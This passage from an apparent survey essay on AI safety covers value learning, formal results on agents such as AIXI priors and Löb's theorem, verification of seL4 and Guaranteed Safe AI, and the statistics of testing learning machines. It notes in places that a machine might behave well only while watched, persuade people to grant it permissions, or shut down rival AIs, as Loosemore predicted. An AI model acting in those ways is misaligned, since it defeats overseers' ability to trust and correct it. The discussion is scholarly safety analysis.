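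Sotala worried that values may have many "degrees of freedom", so that a machine could agree with people in every test but, once it was far more intelligent, extend their values in ways that most people would reject. He described an acquaintance who felt no emotional empathy and had long believed that people cried only as a social strategy, yet had been charming and socially successful throughout. So good social behaviour does not prove that someone understands other people in the usual way or has the usual motives.

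Sotala gave two further reasons to expect machines to diverge. Some people behave decently only while others can hold them to account, and a machine might learn to do the same. Human values also depend on human needs. For example, people who enjoy meat may resist the idea of animal rights, but a machine that does not eat would not.

Sotala contrasted his view with Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis. According to that thesis, a machine will very probably act on human values when it reaches human-level intelligence if people teach it those values consistently as it grows and it has little computing power to spare. Sotala called this basically the opposite of his own thesis, but both could be true, because Goertzel's is about a machine that has just reached the human level and Sotala's is about what happens to its values afterwards. A successful test of Goertzel's thesis would therefore not settle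 Sotala's.

Even so, Sotala had become more optimistic by 2015. He had once thought humanity would very probably fail even if its best minds worked on the problem as carefully as they could, but he now thought they would probably solve it if they took it seriously.

### From proof to prohibition

MIRI has moved in the other direction. In 2005 Wilson was willing to let AGI development go ahead without structural verification if verification proved impossible. In 2025 MIRI's president and its co-founder told the public nobody should build superhuman AI under present conditions. Part of the change was in how they made their case. According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believes that people are tired of cautious messages and may turn against AI if they hear the danger described plainly.

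Critics of the book have asked for better evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work is a target of such warnings, complain that it relies on parables and vague theory. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that AI will gain new abilities, but argues that the book greatly underestimates how easily people could stay in control. According to Lawfare, the thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. On the third question, Goertzel expected in 2010 that a long period of experiments on weaker machines would teach people what theory could not.

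## What formal theories of agents have proved and where the proofs stop

Loosemore expected mathematics to reveal little about a mind before somebody built one. Theorists have since proved a fair amount about agents in general, though some of their results limit what such proofs can achieve.

### AIXI's optimality depends on its prior

AIXI weights each program by its length, which depends on the universal computer *U* that runs it. For prediction alone, the choice of *U* hardly matters, because changing it alters the number of errors by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no such bound holds for AIXI's actions.

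For any computable policy, such as "always use the ford", there is a possible world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives another reward once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter constructed a *U* that gives this world a very high weight, which produces what they call a dogmatic prior.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the delivery robot averages 0.4 at the ford but would average 0.9 at the bridge. If the prior makes the punishing world 100 times as probable as all the others together, trying the bridge has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, so the robot takes the ford. Nothing it observes there is evidence about whether it is in the punishing world, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 and the robot never learns that the bridge is better.

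Such a *U* need not give ordinary worlds a very low probability, because an ordinary program needs only about seven extra bits to run on it. The problem also affects other Bayesian agents. They can avoid it in worlds where no mistake is permanent if they look far enough ahead, but a robot can make a permanent mistake, such as falling in the river.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even that of a robot that never moves, because for any choice an agent might make, some environment rewards exactly that choice. With a suitable *U*, doing nothing also scores close to the maximum on a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops even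 the bounded version of AIXI from taking any action.

AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but not those of actions it never tries. More exploration can correct a bad prior, and the agent BayesExp explores enough to approach the best possible reward on average. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp would have to take actions that it calculated were probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the best policy still available there is easy to find, even though its rewards are low.

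These results weaken Yudkowsky's comparison between measuring intelligence and measuring lift. Two engineers who chose different versions of *U* would eventually agree on predictions but might never agree on how to act. The standard works well only where people already agree on a prior, as they might for a robot that only has to cross one river.

Michael Timothy Bennett argued in his 2025 doctoral thesis that treating a mind as software is a mistake, which he calls "computational dualism". What a program does depends on the machine that runs it, so a claim about the program's intelligence alone can't be objective. He also proposes that learners should prefer the hypothesis that rules out the least while still fitting the evidence, instead of the shortest one. He proved that this is the best general rule if all tasks are equally likely. But assuming that all tasks are equally likely is itself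 a kind of prior, so the proof does not remove the need to choose one.

### Strong predictors have to be complex

AIXI can be defined briefly but is impossible to run. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) ruled out one version of a runnable alternative that would be nearly as short and nearly as good.

Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, one can write an only slightly longer program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each guess, producing a sequence the predictor always gets wrong. So a predictor that can learn every sequence printed by a program of up to *n* bits must itself be at least about *n* bits long, even if it has unlimited time and data.

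Such predictors do exist. One of them runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and copies one that fits the digits so far. To determine when it can stop waiting for their output, it needs a built-in count of how many of those programs print for ever. Turing's result means that no general method can calculate this count.

Legg then proved that beyond a certain *n*, nobody can prove that any particular program is such a predictor. Suppose someone could prove this of a program for *n* = 1,000,000. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order and print the first program proved to be such a predictor. This search program would describe the predictor in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction, because a predictor that powerful has no short description. Legg estimated that the limit is around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems. He concluded that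 the development of very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

That resembles Loosemore's argument, but another result in the same paper makes it less relevant to real machines. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, at least from some point on, generates the *n*th digit in fewer than 2^*n* steps. The sequences it cannot learn are practically impossible to compute, since 2^300 is already about 10^90, so a robot is unlikely to encounter one. However, the short predictor is impractically slow, and Legg did not establish how simple a fast one could be.

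His theorem is also about proving that a program is powerful. Wilson wanted to prove that a machine's goals stay within bounds, which a designer might be able to do without knowing how much the machine can learn.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A machine that can rewrite itself raises a further problem. Suppose it acts only when it has proved, in a formal system *S*, that the action is safe, and it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove that the successor's actions will be safe, but it knows only that each will have a safety proof in *S*. It therefore needs to prove, within *S*, "if *S* proves that this action is safe, then the action is safe".

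In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if *S* proves "if *S* proves *P*, then *P*", then *S* already proves *P* itself. *S* can therefore prove that conditional only when it is no use, because *P* is already provable without it. The argument uses a self-referential sentence *L*, "if *S* proves *L*, then *P*".

1. If *S* proves *L*, then *S* also proves that it does, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together with *L* itself, this gives a proof of *P*. The same reasoning works inside *S*, so *S* proves "if *S* proves *L*, then *S* proves *P*".
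2. By assumption, *S* proves "if *S* proves *P*, then *P*". Joining the two statements gives "if *S* proves *L*, then *P*", which is *L*.
3. So *S* proves *L*, and by step 1 it proves *P*.

If *S* proved the general claim that everything it proves is true, it would also prove that 0 = 1. The machine can therefore approve only successor actions that it can already prove safe, which defeats the purpose of leaving those proofs to the successor. One way to avoid this is to give the successor a weaker system that *S* can prove sound, but then each generation has less mathematics to work with than the one before.

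In 2013 the researcher Paul Christiano tried replacing truth with probability, as Yudkowsky reported in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues worked out the idea at a MIRI workshop, after a week in which they had shown that one version after another could not work. Let P assign a probability to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. The principle they wanted was

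$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\text{‘}\varphi\text{’}) < b\big) = 1 .$$

If the probability of a sentence lies between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. Requiring it to know the exact probability would bring back paradoxes. One example is the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability of less than 30 per cent", which is true if you assign it 29 per cent and false if you assign it 30 per cent. Christiano's solution is to assign it 30 per cent but leave the system very slightly unsure of its own assignment. The system then gives a 30 per cent chance that the probability it assigns is slightly under 30 per cent and a 70 per cent chance that it is slightly over.

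The group used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate it. No program could do so, because P must give a probability of 1 to every statement provable in arithmetic and 0 to every refutable one, and no program can always tell the two apart.

Yudkowsky cautioned that they had not yet shown that this would remove Löb's obstacle. P satisfies the principle for each sentence, but to trust its own reasoning, a machine must also accept the principle as a general statement about itself. Researchers later found a serious limit here: no coherent P that satisfies the principle can give positive probability to the claim that P is coherent and satisfies it for all sentences.

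In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, Loosemore objected that the work mattered only if an AI's intelligence depended on the strength of its proof system. He expected most AIs capable of human-level intelligence to be complex systems that did not depend on a proof system. A participant answered that the work was about whether a machine can hold thoughts such as "everything I think is pretty likely to be true", rather than about making its proofs stronger. The participant thought the only alternatives to formal logic were major new mathematics or systems whose reasoning people understood only empirically.

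Another commenter in the same discussion asked why the AI could not solve Löb's problem itself. The reply was that people might well build systems that modified themselves successfully before anyone had a theory of stable goals, much as evolution produced people without one. This is close to Loosemore's forecast, but it was offered as a reason to develop the theory sooner.

Löb's theorem prevents a machine from trusting a whole proof system, but not from proving particular facts about its successor. For example, if a fixed limiter blocks every speed request above a maximum, the machine can prove, without trusting any of the successor's proofs, that the successor will never exceed that maximum. This works only for properties that a simple mechanism can check directly, and such a mechanism cannot check whether a parcel has reached the right person.

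Self-reference also limits what a system can safely claim. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They proved that, under these definitions, no system can be all three.

Such a conflict can arise when a program asks the system whether that same program will ever stop, then does the opposite of what the system predicts, or stops if the system declines to answer. A safe system has to decline, so anyone who trusts it can work out that the program stops, but the system cannot give that answer. A person couldn't answer correctly either if the program consulted that person instead. The result depends on requiring an AGI to match people on every question, including trick questions about itself.

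### An agent inside its world

AIXI acts on and observes its environment as if from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not part of the game. Nothing that happens in the game can change how the player thinks. A delivery robot carries its computer with it, so a fall into a river could damage the part that makes its choices. AIXI can learn that rewards stop after a fall, but it cannot represent the river changing AIXI's own policy.

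Other agents cause a related difficulty. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. AIXI's guarantees assume that the true world is among its hypotheses, so they do not apply in this case. A machine with limited computing power has the same problem if it takes longer to choose an action than any world among its hypotheses takes to run.

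Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same method as everything else. They tested this "joint AIXI" in one of the simplest possible environments, which returns each action as the reward. Although a person would see the pattern almost at once, for some sequences of actions the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls towards zero.

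Those sequences come from an imagined adversary, and the agent might never produce one, so nobody knows whether joint AIXI would fail in practice. Adjusting the probabilities lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment, even against the adversary. Nobody has settled whether the adjustment also works when the environment involves chance.

Researchers at MIRI had found a better repair in 2015. They added an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that use the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases, much as Christiano's P leaves some uncertainty about itself. An agent with this oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. A known procedure approximates the oracle more closely the longer it runs, and Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a promising route to approximating AIXI. But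 the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about a machine that makes itself faster.

### Competent agents contain world models

Unlike the results so far, which work out how a given design would behave, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from behaviour and works out what an agent must have learned to produce it. The paper proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must contain a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

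They assume a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and with probabilities that never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. One can then work out the probability *p* that an action leads from one state to another, just from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

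$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose the robot will attempt a slippery crossing ten times and must first commit to either "at most *k* attempts succeed" or "more than *k* succeed". If each attempt has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than" when *k* is six and "at most" when *k* is seven. From this switch, an observer can infer, without looking inside the agent, that its choices reflect a success rate of about 0.7.

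With *n* = 101, δ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.7, the error is at most about 0.07. Raising δ to 0.5 increases the bound only to about 0.09, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have learned a good deal about its world. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal even when nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

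They also tried the method on trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their world. It also showed that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

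The theorem holds for any architecture, including a trained network or a tangled system of the units in Loosemore's concept-builder story, so it is an example of deriving something about a general agent without knowing its local mechanisms. But it assumes the agent is competent, which designers would usually have to establish by testing, and it shows what the agent has learned about the world, not what its goals are. Richens and colleagues also stress that they proved only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it to plan.

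For safety, the biggest weakness is rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident, the same formula with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of nearly five in a thousand. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's competence requirement and still have almost no information about the accident.

### What the proof about seL4 covers

The most impressive proofs about working software concern things much simpler than minds. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a machine-checked proof that the microkernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C code, met its specification. The project took about 20 person-years, including work on tools.

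The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code worked correctly. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. They also covered the kernel's ability to keep programs from reading or changing one another's data, but not information that leaks through timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use timing to read protected memory on many common processors. The kernel could be vulnerable on such hardware even if its code matched its specification.

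Wilson's approach gains some support from seL4, whose engineers designed the kernel for verification and gave up features that would have made the proof harder. The guarantee about memory also holds however complicated the programs running on the kernel are. Even if nobody understood the reasoning of a learning machine running on seL4, the machine could not write to memory without permission as long as the assumptions held. But it could still persuade a person to grant that permission.

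### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a group that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed to extend this kind of assurance to the effects of AI on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action.
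- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI's outputs meet the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that they do not.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI had spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers understood the theory better.

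Wilson wanted to build the whole machine from parts that allowed a proof. The 2024 proposal doesn't restrict the AI at the centre in this way, because the verifier can check its outputs however it produced them. This largely avoids Loosemore's objection about the complexity of the machine, but the complexity of the outside world, including the people in it, remains.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this minimum is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which people would have to estimate from observation.

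A model can also avoid detailed prediction by assuming the worst case. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second, over a quarter of a metre. The model allows pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, so a pedestrian can cover 1.5 metres in that time. If the robot starts to brake whenever anyone comes within 1.75 metres, it will have stopped before anyone can touch it. A real robot would need an extra margin for its reaction time. The proof needs only an upper limit on how fast people move, not a theory of their psychology, but a robot that follows this rule may never get through a crowd.

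Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate enough world models are possible. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports part of this argument, and they suggest extracting world models from capable agents to help make those agents safe. But a verifier needs a model that is reliable for every plan the AI might propose, which is more than an attacker needs to find one plan that works. A model extracted from an agent could be weakest on the rare events that a safety proof has to cover.

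Critics focus on the gap between the model and the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that formal methods will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, where verification covered the internal workings of the lander's software but not the landing itself. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal leaves the problem unsolved, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time working out specific threats directly.

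*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but denies that the model has to be complete. It can be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing what it will be. Engineers can also monitor the running system and hand control to a simple backup when events depart from the model. The verifier then only has to show, a few steps at a time, that the backup could still bring the system to safety. This suits a robot that can stop, but it helps much less with an AI that gives advice, because nobody can take back advice that a person has already read.

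Writing a specification is as hard as building a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from none to a complete formal statement of everything people might want in every situation. Engineers already write specifications for avoiding collisions, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. In a comment on Dickson's post, one proponent of formal methods argued that people should design systems whose safety can be verified. This rule is sensible for a power station's control software, but it would exclude many of the things people want a general intelligence to do.

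Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to put the idea into practice through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its Technical Area 2 was meant to support the development of a general-purpose workflow for making AI systems safe in this way. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped choosing a team for that part, and its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the part as cancelled. Citing the rapid advance of AI, ARIA has turned the programme to general tools for mathematical assurance, with cybersecurity as a major application. This shifts effort towards software, where a model of the relevant world is easiest to write down, but it does not show that the original plan was impossible.

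### When proofs become cheap

The revised plan in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* relies on large groups of AI agents to produce verified software quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days, the company reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and Axiom Math reported that the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

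This greatly weakens an old objection to Wilson's approach, that a proof about a large system would take too much labour. The twenty person-years needed to verify a microkernel were a serious obstacle in 2009. If agents can write such proofs in days, designers can verify far more software and repeat the proof whenever they change the code.

But the mathematicians already knew exactly what they wanted to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^n + *b*^n = *c*^n when *n* is greater than 2, and a reader can compare that sentence with its formal version in a few minutes. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people must judge whether the statement is the one they meant.

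Agents might soon prove that the delivery robot hands parcels only to people its software classifies as recipients. The proof would still hold if the robot later learned to classify a burglar as a recipient. Somebody has to compare the software's classifications with the actual people at the door to find out whether they are right.

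## What testing a complete system would require

Comparing a robot's classifications with the people at the door means testing a working machine. Loosemore wanted research to start with such tests. In October 2005 he described a software tool that would let a researcher who was not an expert programmer produce 100 designs for a mind, each with different local mechanisms. The researcher would give all 100 the same data from an environment, study what happened inside each, and compare their behaviour. This would take a week, and the next week the researcher would start on another 100.

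A month earlier Loosemore had cited the complexity argument as one reason attempts to build an AGI without good tools would probably fail. He returned to the idea in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, where he proposed "generators", templates with adjustable settings that produce large families of related models. The settings might include how quickly a memory fades and how many neighbours each unit exchanges messages with.

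Loosemore meant the 2005 tool for other kinds of design as well as his own. He pointed out that people could also use it to build logic-based minds, and he expected it to embarrass them into showing how their mechanisms coped with real senses and movements. Wilson replied that a tool general enough for every design would add nothing useful to any of them and would just be another programming language. That is a fair objection to a tool for inventing minds, but the two sides also disagreed about how certain designs would turn out. With a shared tool, they could have run a Bayesian design and a tangled one in the same world and compared the results.

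The other half of the programme consisted of small trials of motivation in virtual worlds. Loosemore wanted to see whether the minds stayed stable and cooperated, and how they reacted to threats. He also hoped to follow their "thoughts" and spot early signs of a breakdown. Wilson thought the trials were dangerous and doubted that the results would carry over to more capable minds.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

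Loosemore asked Wilson when he had last built a complete AGI and checked that it stayed stable while it learned and dealt with the real world. Wilson answered that nobody had ever built one and that past attempts had taken years or decades, so he did not see how such a test could be a standard for research. His answer was reasonable, and Loosemore had not met the standard either, but it is still worth working out what a machine would have to do to meet it.

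One requirement, according to Loosemore, is that the machine form its own concepts in contact with a real environment. Researchers can check for this by moving the machine to an environment its designers did not plan for. A delivery robot that learned to navigate among bridges and fords could spend a month in a town where people cross the river by ferry, with no changes to its code. If it learns to plan around a ferry that runs only between six in the morning and ten at night, it has formed a concept that nobody gave it.

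The designers also have to publish what the machine starts with, including its prior and any lessons they plan to give it. If they change the program during a run, they have to end that run and start another. Otherwise their corrections would count as the machine's learning.

The environment has to be hard enough to separate good designs from bad ones. Researchers can check this by testing a few deliberately stupid machines in it. If a robot that always takes the ford scores nearly as well as the best design, the environment is too easy.

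Both sides then need to write down what they expect. The designer of a Bayesian robot might predict that after a year, events it rates as 70 per cent likely will happen between 65 and 75 per cent of the time. Loosemore predicted that such a machine would gradually stop working, and he would have to add a date and a score below which it counts as having stopped. Without written predictions this specific, a designer whose machine fails in the tenth month can say that it only needed more memory, and Loosemore can say that a machine that works would have failed in the second year.

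One run per design is rarely enough, because how a learning machine develops depends partly on luck. Suppose a design's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one design is truly 5 points better than another. With one run of each, the worse design will score higher about 36 per cent of the time. With 32 runs of each, its average will be higher about 2 per cent of the time. The problem is worse with more designs. If 100 equally good designs are run once each, the top score will typically be about 25 points above the average by luck alone, so the researcher has to run the winner again before believing the result.

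To learn why a design works, researchers can remove one mechanism at a time and let the machine develop again from the start without it. This is the most direct check on Loosemore's story of the concept-builders, in which a mind collapses without a few mechanisms that look like noise. But this method can mislead when one mechanism can make up for the loss of another. A robot with both a map and a compass may still get home if it loses either one, so researchers who test them separately would conclude that neither matters. A mechanism that makes a machine explore could also be essential while it learns and useless afterwards, so removing it after the machine has learned would show nothing about how the machine became intelligent.

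### The cost of the search

Wilson doubted that anyone could usefully try 100 designs a week, because people can only invent and enter new designs so fast. The designs would either have very simple specifications, making the search too coarse, or be very similar to one another, making the search too slow for such an enormous space. He allowed that the plan could work if intelligence came in separate modules, somebody had already built all of them, and the only question was how to connect them, but then the hard work would be building the modules.

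If the search has to cover every possible design, it could take centuries. Twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether memories fade or whether units can produce offspring, give 2^20 = 1,048,576 designs. At 100 a week, trying them all would take about 200 years. At 100 an hour, it would take just over a year. But each added choice doubles the number of designs, so this 168-fold increase in speed would allow only seven more choices in the original 200 years.

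Experimenters in other fields almost never try every combination. In 1946 the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a family of screening designs, one of which lets a researcher estimate the separate effects of 20 mechanisms from 24 machines. Each mechanism is present in 12 machines and absent from the other 12. Every other mechanism is present in half of each group, so its effect cancels out when the researcher compares the two groups' averages. Loosemore's tool could screen 20 mechanisms this way in less than two days.

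The method works only if each mechanism contributes more or less independently of the others. A smaller version, with three mechanisms and four machines, shows how it fails otherwise. Here mechanisms A and B add 8 points when both are present, but neither adds anything without the other, and C adds nothing.

| Mechanisms present | Score |
|---|---|
| C only | 0 |
| A only | 0 |
| B only | 0 |
| A, B and C | 8 |

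The two machines with C average 4 and the two without it average 0, so C seems to add 4 points. A and B get the same estimate. The researcher would need to test all eight combinations to see that C has no effect. In the 24-machine version, each such interaction distorts several estimates at once, and 20 mechanisms have 190 pairs that might interact.

If the parts of a mind interact as much as Loosemore believed, the 24-machine screening method is the wrong one for minds, but a more thorough test would still need far fewer than a million machines. Estimating each individual effect and each pairwise interaction takes at least 211 machines, or a little over two weeks. Adding every three-way interaction raises the number to 1,351, or about three months. If each machine needs ten runs because results vary by chance, the test would take about two and a half years, which is still practical for a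 research project.

The length of the search depends mainly on how many choices have to be right at the same time, as in the story of the concept-builders. If only ten of the twenty choices matter and all ten must be right, one design in 1,024 works, and a researcher who picks designs at random will find one in about ten weeks. If all twenty must be right, the search again takes about two centuries. Nobody knew in 2005 which of these cases a mind resembled, and the complexity argument doesn't include an estimate of how many choices must be right together. A few months of Loosemore's own programme would have begun to provide one.

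Wilson's complaint about similar designs also matters less for Loosemore than for most people, because Loosemore wanted to start near the human mind and vary the details, and a generator is well suited to that. Similar designs would have been a problem for him only if his starting point was wrong. Wilson mentioned one earlier project of this kind, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. Lenat tried hundreds of hand-written heuristics and guided the search himself, while the program explored changes to its own design.

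AI coding tools have since made it much faster to write variants of a program, which weakens Wilson's point about how fast people can enter designs. But the tools do not shorten the time a machine needs to develop. If each design needs a year in its world, a researcher who starts 100 a week will have 5,200 running at once before the first one finishes.

### Three million clean trials

Finding a design that works well is easier than showing that it almost never does something terrible. The mathematics for showing this comes from engineers who worked on aircraft and other systems where a software fault can kill people.

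If a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, researchers often reject a value of *p* if it would make the result they observed less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that survives is the one for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a hundred. To bring the limit down to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

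A robot that delivers 50 parcels a day would need 164 years to make 3 million deliveries, though 1,000 identical robots could make them in 60 days. Somebody also has to judge whether each delivery was right. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one person working full time.

The formula for *n* trials appears in a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an aircraft computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. If a single copy were tested, the first failure would take more than a million years, on average, to appear. With 10,000 copies tested at once, it would take 114 years.

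They found few ways round this. Testing faster than real time helps only for slow systems. If a computer acted on one input a day, testers who could run each input in a tenth of a second could reach the same standard in 1.3 years. A speeded-up virtual world offers the same advantage if it resembles the real one and if judging the results takes no longer than producing them.

Another way to make a program more reliable is to have several teams write separate versions and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million trials, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion trials. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Loosemore's many weak constraints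 also depend on the assumption that failures are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in Bayesian terms. Someone who knows nothing about a program beforehand and watches it run for *t* hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance that it will last another 9,000 is only one in ten. In a case they worked through, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but is prepared to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

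For rare disasters, most of the confidence must therefore come from something other than trials. Wilson's structural verification is one possible source, because a proof that a machine cannot leave certain bounds would justify a strong prior belief, and testing would then check the proof's assumptions. Loosemore hoped for "other indications" of Friendliness in place of guarantees. The arithmetic does not rule these out, but it means that a record of good behaviour cannot be the main one if the acceptable risk is very small.

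### When the machine keeps learning

All these figures depend on *p* staying the same from one trial to the next. Butler and Finelli mention in a footnote that a system whose failure rate changes over time would need even more testing, because engineers would have to estimate the rate separately for each point in the system's working life. They saw no reason to expect a solution for a changing rate if the problem was hopeless for a constant one.

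A complete system, in Loosemore's sense, never stops changing, so a test shows only how it behaves during the period tested. The 1,000 robots made 3 million deliveries without a problem, but only in their first 60 days. If a robot's concept of a recipient starts to drift only in its second year, the test could not have revealed it.

Learning creates a further problem because each robot forms its concepts from the streets and people it happens to meet, so the robots do not stay identical. If one upbringing in 10,000 leads to a dangerous concept, a test with 1,000 robots has a 90 per cent chance of including no such robot, however many parcels they deliver. To set a limit on the share of upbringings that go wrong, researchers therefore have to count upbringings. If 1,000 upbringings all go well, the limit is 3 in 1,000. A limit of one in a million would require 3 million good upbringings.

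The designers can make the test deliveries useful evidence again by switching off learning before the test and leaving it off when the robots go to work. They would then understand the product much better, but it would no longer be a complete system, and it could not adapt when the town built a new bridge.

Another option is to keep a few test robots older than any robot in service. Aircraft makers similarly put a test airframe through more simulated flights than any aeroplane of that type is allowed to make, so that fatigue cracks appear there first. This works because the same loads have much the same effect on every airframe. Test robots would be a poorer guide, because a robot that spends two years in a test town may not learn the same things as one that spends two years somewhere else.

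In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) himself gave a reason to expect large changes in a machine's motives, the part that matters most. He described how he sometimes lost patience with his son under stress and afterwards wished he could switch his anger off for good. A machine with access to its own design could do this, although a person can't. He concluded that the machine's final motives would result from a feedback loop between its understanding and its ability to change itself, and were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with".

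Loosemore posted the idea that a mind's starting motives do not fix its final ones two months before he proposed the small trials of motivational systems. If he was right, comparing minds with different starting motives in those trials would tell researchers little about where a more capable mind would end up. Researchers could test the idea by letting small machines edit their own motives from 100 different starting points and checking whether they arrive at similar ones. Loosemore expected a machine motivated only by curiosity to lean slightly towards compassion, but he thought this would happen only above a certain threshold of understanding, which the small machines would not reach.

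In the same message he predicted that the first such machine to choose compassion would shut down its rivals until it could redesign their motives. If he was right, nobody could repeat the only experiment that could confirm his optimism, which is close to the argument that people get only one chance.

### Tests that the machine can recognise

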